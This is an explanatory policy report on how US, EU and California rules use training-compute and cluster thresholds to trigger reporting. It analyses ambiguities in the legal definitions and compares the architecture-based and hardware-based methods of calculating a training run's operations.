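# Identifying AI Training Runs and Chip Purchases Above National-Security Thresholds Through Reporting

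## Compute thresholds and the reports that depend on them

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a law places a duty on a company or puts its AI model into a special category. The United States, the European Union and California have all adopted such thresholds since 2023. Most of the rules built on them rely on self-reporting, in which a company determines whether it has crossed the threshold and then tells a public authority. These reports give a government a short list of who is training the most powerful models, or assembling the computers to do so, without requiring it to watch the whole industry. Because companies report on themselves, the government also needs a way to check whether the reports are true and whether any are missing.

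### Training runs and their size

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe training as a repeated process. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. A computer repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from the data. A training run is one such process from start to finish. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The usual unit is the FLOP, which is one such operation (short for "floating-point operation", after a common way of storing numbers). Developers of large models typically do one very big run first, called pre-training, and then further rounds of post-training to improve the model's behaviour or its skill at particular tasks. Laws differ on which of these stages count.

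FLOP, a count of operations, is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. FLOP/s measures how fast a machine can compute, not how much it has computed. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The first US reporting regime set its threshold for a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand A100s would need a little over a year at full speed to reach that threshold, and longer in practice, because real workloads achieve only part of a chip's theoretical maximum, a share engineers call utilisation.

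### Why governments chose this number

The case for regulating by training compute starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink in a fairly regular way as developers use more compute to train it. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and many of those capabilities are dual-use. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers of a network.

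Heim and Koessler add some practical reasons. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before the run begins. An outside party, such as the cloud company that rented out the machines, can confirm it without learning the developer's trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold leaves out small firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large runs need buildings full of equipment that uses a lot of power, and that governments can restrict who gets the chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to see or withhold.

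Compute is not a measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler do not claim that it is. Some high-compute models pose little risk, and some small ones pose a good deal. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether compute is a sound proxy for risk at all and warned that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, after which tests of the models themselves help determine what precautions developers must take. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since a needless report creates only some paperwork for the developer and takes some of the regulator's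 time. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because no report arrives to prompt the closer look that could reveal the mistake.

President Biden created a reporting duty on national-security grounds when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster is a set of machines networked closely enough to work on one training run. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

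Commerce gave its reasons the following year in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Much of the reasoning concerns the military's use of AI rather than dangerous AI. The department argued that manufacturers already put AI models into military aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software, so the government needs to know how many US companies can build the strongest models, whether those models are reliable enough for defence work, and how well the companies protect them from attack. It then raised the fear that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use such models, for instance to develop biological weapons or exploit software flaws.

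By November 2026, the focus had shifted to foreign adversaries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, justifies limits on rented computing power on the grounds that certain foreign companies could use it to train and run models that help build weapons or support cyber-espionage and disinformation.

### Definition, measurement and check

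Every reporting regime based on a compute threshold needs a legal definition of what counts, including which operations and which stages of training. The company has to measure its own activity against that definition, usually from the model's design or from its records of chips and hours. The regulator then needs a way to verify the result.

The last of these is the least developed. Ansari reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that all relied on figures supplied by the companies. None had an independent technical way to verify that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed every relevant run. None could rule out that a developer had stayed under a threshold by technical means, such as distributing training across reporting boundaries.

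A report can fail by being incorrect. Suppose a developer uses 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but leaves a long round of post-training out of the total and reports 0.9 × 10²⁶. The report covers the right model, but its figure is too low, so the regulator wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold.

A report can be accurate but incomplete if the company leaves out something it should have reported. Suppose another developer reports one run, with an exact figure, but does not report a second run of the same size on machines it rents abroad. Every statement in the report is true, but the regulator does not know that the second model exists.

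An inspector can catch a wrong number in a report by asking for the logs and redoing the calculation. If a company omits a run, there is no report of it to check, and the regulator depends on somebody else to disclose it, perhaps the company that sold the chips or the one that rented them out. Commerce's 2024 proposal contained a partial remedy. A company that had filed once would have had to keep filing every quarter, and after dropping below the thresholds it would still have had to file seven quarterly statements that nothing had changed. To hide a new run during that time, the company would have had to lie or miss a filing, and either would have been a breach. The remedy would have worked only on companies already known to the department, not on developers that had never filed.

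### Runs, machines and tested abilities

A threshold on the training run, such as the 10²⁶ operations set by Executive Order 14110, applies directly to the activity governments care about. But often only the developer knows the run's total operations, especially when it owns its machines or rents them from several suppliers.

Outsiders can see chip purchases and clusters more easily than training runs, and the machines exist before the run begins. The threshold for clusters is a rate, which Order 14110 set at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, at full speed, would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. A cluster a tenth as large would not have to be reported but could still finish the same run in about four months, which is why the order needed a threshold for runs as well. The cluster threshold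 can also cover machines that aren't used for training, because the owner of a very large cluster may use it only to serve finished models to customers.

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a far lower threshold. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence when they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit is the export-control measure of a chip's power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. For calculations with 16-bit numbers, it comes to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold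 in Order 14110. A customer with that much capacity would need more than four years at full speed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The low threshold fits the Bureau's stated aim, which covers running advanced models as well as training them.

The remaining option is to test what a model can do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, applies the label "covered frontier model" to models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Tested capabilities track the security concern more closely than a count of operations does. But a model must exist before it can be tested, and Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter in 2024 partly because they come late and are hard to do well. Developers who don't know the classified threshold also cannot check their own models against it. Under the order, published as the White House's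 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and the director of the National Security Agency decides. Whether models are labeled correctly therefore depends mainly on the government's own testing. Complete coverage also depends on developers choosing to come forward, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major ones decline.

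### The main regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Date | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | October 2023 | Run above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences); cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second | Developers and cluster owners to the Department of Commerce | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Run above 10²⁵ operations | Model providers to the European Commission | Duties for such models began to apply in August 2025 |
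| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | Run above 10²⁶ operations | Developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services, chiefly on safety incidents | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | June 2026 | Tested cyber capability above a classified threshold | Developers to the federal government, voluntarily | Order in force; framework finished, contents undisclosed as of August 2026 |
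| Remote-access rule (US) | November 2026 | Access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance for companies based in listed countries | Exporters and data-centre operators apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

The Congressional Research Service is the source for the date Order 14110 ended. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose what it contains or when companies will use it.

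Order 14409 and the remote-access rule are national-security instruments. The reporting duty in Order 14110 was too, because it was based in defence law, although much of the information it required, such as the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, was the kind a safety regulator would want. The EU AI Act and SB 53 are safety laws that also use compute thresholds. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society, and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk. In the United States, the 10²⁶ threshold is still in use, although the federal order that introduced it is no longer in force. A developer subject to California law has to know whether its model exceeds that threshold, but the resulting reports go to a state emergency office and concern safety.

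## What the legal definitions count

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 was the first US attempt to define which operations, models and machines count towards a compute threshold. Section 4.2(a) applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who owned the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), how the training and weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Cluster owners had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

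Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for both duties and set temporary ones until then. The department began with a one-time survey in January 2024 and published a proposed rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final, so no company filed a report under the rule. The proposed rule is still the best text to study because it turned a numerical threshold into specific duties with a filing schedule.

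### Operations in a training run

Under the proposed rule, a US company would have had to notify Commerce if it conducted, or planned within six months to conduct, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". A note explains that a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), counts as two operations. This is the most common step in the arithmetic of a neural network. A run with 0.8 × 10²⁶ such steps therefore comes to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but a developer who counted each step once would conclude that it was below the threshold. The order had no such note, although Commerce described the method as an industry convention.

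The definition of training is broad and much less exact. It covers "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and it mentions both pre-training and fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training. Post-training therefore counts, but it is less clear whether a developer has to add it to the pre-training total. The rule gives "training" and "training run" the same definition and applies the threshold to a run. A developer might use 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning some months later. If the two stages form one process, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ and the developer has to notify Commerce, but if each stage is a separate run, both fall below the threshold.

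The order's temporary condition applied to any *model* trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which more naturally means the sum across all stages of training. Commerce probably meant the sum too, since it otherwise had little reason to include fine-tuning in the definition. But the change from "model" to "run" gave companies an argument for the narrower reading.

The definition also leaves some smaller questions open. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce thousands of trial answers before any of its parameters change. This takes a lot of computing, and "any process" seems wide enough to include it, but the rule does not mention it. The rule also does not mention work repeated after a crash or runs abandoned halfway. The draft does not prescribe a method for calculating the total, so two companies with identical runs could have reached different totals in good faith.

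### Which models and which companies

The rule's operative text, which would have bound companies, applies to a training run of any AI model. Its preamble, where Commerce explained its reasons, describes the same trigger as a run of a "dual-use foundation model", a much narrower term. Such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labels, contains "at least tens of billions of parameters" and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

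A company that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather would have to notify Commerce under the operative text, but not under the preamble's description. The operative text would normally prevail. It is also easier to apply, because a company can estimate the number of operations before the run starts. The preamble's narrower test would require the company to predict the dangerous abilities of a model it had not yet trained, and to decide whether 12 billion parameters amount to "tens of billions". The broader test would have added little burden. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, and that all new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

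The narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", comes up again after the notification, when Commerce sends its questions. Under the draft, these must address four topics. Three concern dual-use foundation models: the company's activities and the security around them, who holds the weights, and the results of red-team tests. The weather company could truthfully answer that it has no such model. The fourth topic is other information about safety, reliability or national-security concerns, which would have let Commerce press further. The company could therefore work out whether it had to notify Commerce by arithmetic, but to answer the questions it would have had to judge its own model's danger.

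The list of topics does not include the number of operations in a run. It also omits a cluster's location and computing power, which section 4.2(a) of the order specifically required. Commerce could have asked about all of these, since the list was only a minimum. But a company's first email only had to identify the activity, and the draft did not require the company to state the figure that put the activity above the threshold.

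Commerce left models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, to a separate survey. A genetics model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations therefore met the order's lower threshold for such models but was well below the rule's threshold.

The definition of who must report is broad for individuals but narrower for corporate groups. It covers US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, "including foreign branches". It does not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons, whereas a branch is legally part of the company. A US company that trained a model on rented machines in Ireland would have had to report the run. If a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland had trained the model instead, the group could have argued that no report was required.

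### Machines in a cluster

Commerce changed the order's cluster test in several ways, as the comparison shows.

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Machines together in a single data centre | No condition |
| Networking between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum speed for AI training | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
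| Numerical precision | Not stated | Not stated |

Both versions require "transitive" connection. If machine A is linked to B, and B is linked to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link.

Without the location condition, the rule could reach clusters that the order did not. For example, two data centres with 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips each can each perform about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at the usual 16-bit speed, so neither is large enough under the order. If a fast link joins them, they form one cluster under the rule, with a capacity of about 1.2 × 10²⁰. This matters because a developer can spread a large training run over several sites. However, the operative text of the rule refers to "data center networking", and an owner could argue that a cable between two cities does not fit that term. A 2024 Senate bill used the same figure of 10²⁰ operations but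 still required the machines to be physically co-located, which would have excluded both sites.

The rule's higher networking threshold, by contrast, narrows coverage. A site whose machines communicate at 200 Gbit/s met the order's condition but not the rule's. The rule does not specify whether the threshold applies to each link or to each machine. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports can move 1,600 Gbit/s in total, although no single link exceeds the 300 Gbit/s threshold.

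A larger uncertainty comes from numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips generally complete more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Because neither text states which to use, the same threshold can mean two very different clusters:

- At 16 bits, an owner needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second.
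- At 8 bits, about 50,500 are enough.

The phrase "for AI training" gives some guidance because it excludes number formats useful only for running finished models. But developers can train in 16-bit formats, 8-bit formats, or a mixture of the two. Chips that also handle 4-bit numbers would widen the gap further.

Commerce's rule removes one source of confusion by excluding sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some calculations involving zeros and doubles the H100's advertised speed. The order does not mention sparsity. An owner who counted 8-bit operations with sparsity under the order would have reached the threshold with about 25,000 chips, a quarter of the 16-bit figure.

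The threshold for runs does not have this problem, because the number of operations depends on the model and its data. Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation whether they are 8-bit or 16-bit. Commerce could have avoided the problem for clusters by using total processing performance, which multiplies speed by bit length. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format. If the department had 16-bit numbers in mind, it could have set the cluster threshold at a score of 1.6 billion.

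Finally, the order covered anyone who *possessed* a large cluster, while the draft rule is triggered by "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Because those are events, a company that had owned its cluster for years could have argued that none of them applied to it. The draft also doesn't define possession, so it is unclear whether a developer who rents a whole cluster for six months comes into possession of it, or whether only the cloud company does.

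### The filing calendar

The rule set four notification dates a year: 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notification had to include activities planned for the following six months. A company that decided in March to start a large run in September would have had to tell Commerce by 15 April, because that filing covered activities planned until 15 October.

Commerce would then have sent its questions, with no deadline for doing so. The company had 30 calendar days to answer. Each time Commerce found a notification or answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it. It had seven days to respond to follow-up questions about an unclear answer, although it could request an extension. Even with a round of corrections, the exchange about a September run would probably have ended before the run began.

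The notification calendar works less well for a run that a company decides on at short notice. If the company decides on 20 April and starts training on 1 May, its next notification is not due until 15 July. The smallest reportable cluster could finish the run in under twelve days, so the model could be finished long before Commerce heard of it. The company would probably still have to report the run afterward. Although the rule's sentence on the content of a notification mentions only planned activities, the duty to notify also applies to a company that "engages in" a run, and the preamble mentions activities that occurred during the quarter.

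Much also depends on the word "plans", which the draft does not define. A developer may have reserved chips and set a budget for a run without final approval from its board. Companies would have had to decide for themselves how firm an intention had to be to count as a plan. The draft does define "knowledge", by reference to the export-control rules, to include awareness that something is highly probable, but the duties never use the word. Perhaps the drafters removed a knowledge test from an earlier version.

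A company with nothing further to report would have had to file seven quarterly statements over 21 months, and a new run or cluster would have restarted the count.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal since then is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It is mainly a safety bill and would require companies above the threshold to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer it.

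The bill applies to a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The developer with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations of pre-training and 0.4 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning is therefore above the threshold, whereas its status under the Commerce rule was unclear. The bill's definition has no rule for whether a multiply-accumulate step counts as one operation or two, so a developer would have to rely on industry convention.

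The bill defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, has general outputs and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The weather model would fall outside this definition no matter how many operations its training used. Unlike the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the bill's definition has no minimum number of parameters and no test for dangerous abilities.

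The definitions are less clear about when a company's duties begin. A "frontier developer" is an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, but a frontier model is one that *was* trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On the first day of a run planned for 3 × 10²⁶ operations, no such model exists. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, reads the duties as starting on the day the developer crosses the threshold. That reading is workable, but it makes the word "initiated" almost redundant. If "initiated" refers instead to the start of a run that the developer intends to take past the threshold, the duties begin earlier and depend on the developer's plans.

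#### When one company fine-tunes another's model

Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained and published. The definition of a frontier model includes the computing for "the original training run", without specifying who carried it out. Suppose company A trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it, and company B fine-tunes it with another 10²³, less than a thousandth of the original amount. The total for the resulting model is more than 10²⁶ operations. If B's fine-tuning counts as training that model, B is a frontier developer.

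B could reasonably reply that only the 10²³ operations it used itself should count. The bill defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. Every frontier model meets the threshold by definition, so those words add nothing unless they refer to what the developer itself used, and courts generally try to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. But the same clause refers back to the definition of a frontier model for the method of counting, and that method includes the original run.

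The choice of reading changes who has to report:

| Original run by A | Further training by B | If the count includes both companies' operations | If each company counts only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ | A and B | A only |
| 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 × 10²⁶ | B only | Neither |
| 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | B only | B only |

The first reading would cover many small firms that customise published models. The second has a more serious flaw. As the middle row shows, a model can exceed the threshold without any company having to report it. Two companies could deliberately produce such a model by working together.

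The term "substantial modification" does not resolve this. The bill defines it elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That definition makes sense for deciding when a developer must publish a new report, but it is of little use for counting operations, because releasing a model's weights involves no training. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* (2026) points out that the only basis for that official's office is a single line in the bill's list of definitions.

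#### Revenue and spending

The bill divides frontier developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; incident reports |
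| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

In the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the lowest tier covered only companies with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Companies below that floor did not count as frontier developers at all. The Canary Institute objected in its commentary that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the largest models and have no obligations to the government. The July bill removed the revenue floor, which closed that gap but also took away the protection that small fine-tuning firms would have had under the draft. The correct reading of the fine-tuning clause now matters to a firm with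 $2 million in revenue, because a violation can cost up to $1 million a day.

In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, members of Congress who support the bill defend its spending tests, arguing that tying coverage to substantial investment lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. For the upper tiers, the bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to reach those tiers, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion over three years but earned only $10 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to register.

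Companies have to include the revenue and spending of their affiliates, which should prevent a group from splitting itself into small units. But all three parts of the bill's definition of an affiliate involve control *through an intermediary*. Read literally, the definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count towards the subsidiary's tier. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, and a court might well refuse to read the definition that way.

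As in the Commerce proposal, the bill's threshold determines who has to report, but companies don't have to report the figure that put them above it. Large developers would file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts. The report on a new model would include its release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments. Neither list includes training compute. The government also wouldn't get six months' notice of a run, because developers would publish the model report when they deploy the model, or shortly before. A company that wrongly decided it was below the threshold would file nothing, and the Under Secretary would not routinely receive any figure that might reveal the mistake.

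#### A threshold that can only rise

The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and decide whether an increase was warranted. The aim is for each threshold, given advances in algorithms and hardware, to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others.

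These instructions conflict with the limit on the official's power. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. Suppose that by 2029 a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations produces a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. If models of that ability present catastrophic risk, the bill's own criterion points to a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵, but only Congress could set it. The Canary Institute wants the power reversed, so that the official could lower the threshold rather than raise it. A power to move it in either direction would fit the criterion better. Section 4.2(b) of the 2023 order was closer to this, because it required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly and did not limit the direction. By contrast, under another bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the Secretary of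 Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

#### Status of the bill

The FRONTIER Act has not passed and is unlikely to pass in its July form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no action since. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the sponsors were rewriting it. Ten days earlier, Trahan had released a new summary in which stricter state laws would survive, but the full text was not yet public. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*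 (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier-model safety, but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. The sponsors therefore have time to fix the fine-tuning clause and the definition of an affiliate.

A reader can tell from these texts where two careful lawyers could give the same company different advice, but not which advice the company would follow. Under the Commerce rule, the owner of 70,000 H100s could have counted 8-bit operations and reported its cluster, or counted 16-bit operations and not reported it. It might also have asked the department which to count, or bought slower network equipment so that the rule didn't apply under either count.

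## Calculating the compute of a training run

After deciding which operations the law counts, a developer can calculate how many there were either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Commerce's proposed rule and the FRONTIER Act leave the choice of method to the company. The European Commission accepts either method and has published guidance on what to include.

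### From the model's design

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The architecture method uses an approximation for the work a model does on each token during training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 comes from following a single parameter through one step of training. Most parameters are weights in large grids of numbers. In the forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction, each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes a new list y. Every entry in y is a weighted sum:

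yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Each weight W takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 operations per parameter per token.

The computer then compares the prediction with the correct answer and works back through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, E. This backward pass involves two calculations at every layer:

- How the error depends on the layer's inputs: ∂E/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ (∂E/∂yᵢ). The preceding layer needs this result to do its own calculation.
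- How the error depends on the weights: ∂E/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂E/∂yᵢ) xⱼ, added up over all the tokens in a batch.

Each calculation again requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass uses 4 operations per weight and the whole step uses 6. Changing the weights takes further arithmetic, but the computer does this only once per batch, which may contain millions of tokens.

Pre-training a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, all used for every token, on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This is below the US threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer then uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

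The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. That computation grows with the length of the passages the model reads. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculated the error for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained this model mainly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. That error would matter to a developer whose simple estimate was 9.5 × 10²⁵, but to few others. Developers would need the detailed calculation if they started to train mostly on very long passages.

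A much larger error is possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Suppose such a model has 2 × 10¹² parameters, uses 2 × 10¹¹ of them per token and trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens. The correct total is 3.6 × 10²⁵. Putting the full parameter count into the formula would give 3.6 × 10²⁶ and wrongly place the model above the US threshold.

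Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. A frozen parameter requires 4 operations per token instead of 6, because the computer can skip calculating how the error depends on that parameter.

### From chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cluster would complete 2.56 × 10²⁶ operations. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish, so the actual total is lower. The run would total 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation and 9.0 × 10²⁵ at 35%, and would cross the 10²⁶ threshold at 39%.

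The developer knows the number of chips and the dates from its own records, and the peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the uncertain input. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Across that range, the same run could use anywhere from 5.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Before training starts, a developer has to predict utilisation from smaller tests or earlier runs.

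Engineers can measure utilisation during training by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processes each second by 6N, which gives useful operations per second, and dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. This figure is good for judging efficiency, but if a developer puts it into the hardware formula, the chips, hours and peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × N × D. The two methods then agree even if N or D is wrong. The hardware method is an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as counters inside the chips.

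Utilisation can also include operations that don't count. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again. If they recompute everything, the chips perform an additional forward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8. The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends excluding recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The European Commission excludes it too. If the 40% in the example included full recomputation, only three-quarters of the operations would count and the total would fall to 7.7 × 10²⁵.

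Peak speed and utilisation must also refer to the same number format. A developer who measured 40% utilisation against the H100's 16-bit peak, then multiplied by the 8-bit peak, would report 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations for a run of half that size. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format. This may overstate the total, but is unlikely to make a run above the threshold appear to be below it.

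The hardware method's main advantage is that it works for any training technique. It counts unusual steps, such as long searches for good answers, that the 6 × N × D formula would miss. But it also counts failed work and other operations the law may exclude, which the developer has to subtract using separate records. It covers only machines whose use the developer can see. If a developer pays another company for access to a model and uses its output as training data, the method misses the compute used to generate that output, because the work takes place on the other company's chips.

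### The European Commission's guidance

The EU AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ operations to the "cumulative" compute used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain this term. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The threshold has not changed, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing it.

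A provider may use the architecture method, the hardware method or any other, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. It has to document its assumptions and count all operations equally, whatever the number format. The first estimate is due before the large pre-training run begins, since the provider will already have set aside the computing power. If that estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its compute use in case the total later exceeds the threshold. A provider that has to notify the Commission gives its figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how it calculated the figure.

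Because of the 30% margin, a provider can follow the guidelines and still wrongly conclude that its model is below the threshold. For example, an estimate of 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations is within the margin even if the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵. The Commission could have avoided this by requiring a notification whenever the upper end of the margin passes the threshold, although some providers slightly below the threshold would then have had to notify unnecessarily.

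The technical guidance also contains an error. The guidelines limit the 6 × N × D formula to "large" models, so that attention makes up a negligible share of the computation. They define a model as large if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. For a passage of 131,000 tokens, that is only about 11,000 parameters. Every modern language model has far more, so the test does not identify cases where the formula underestimates compute. The test was probably meant to use the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, instead of its number of parameters.

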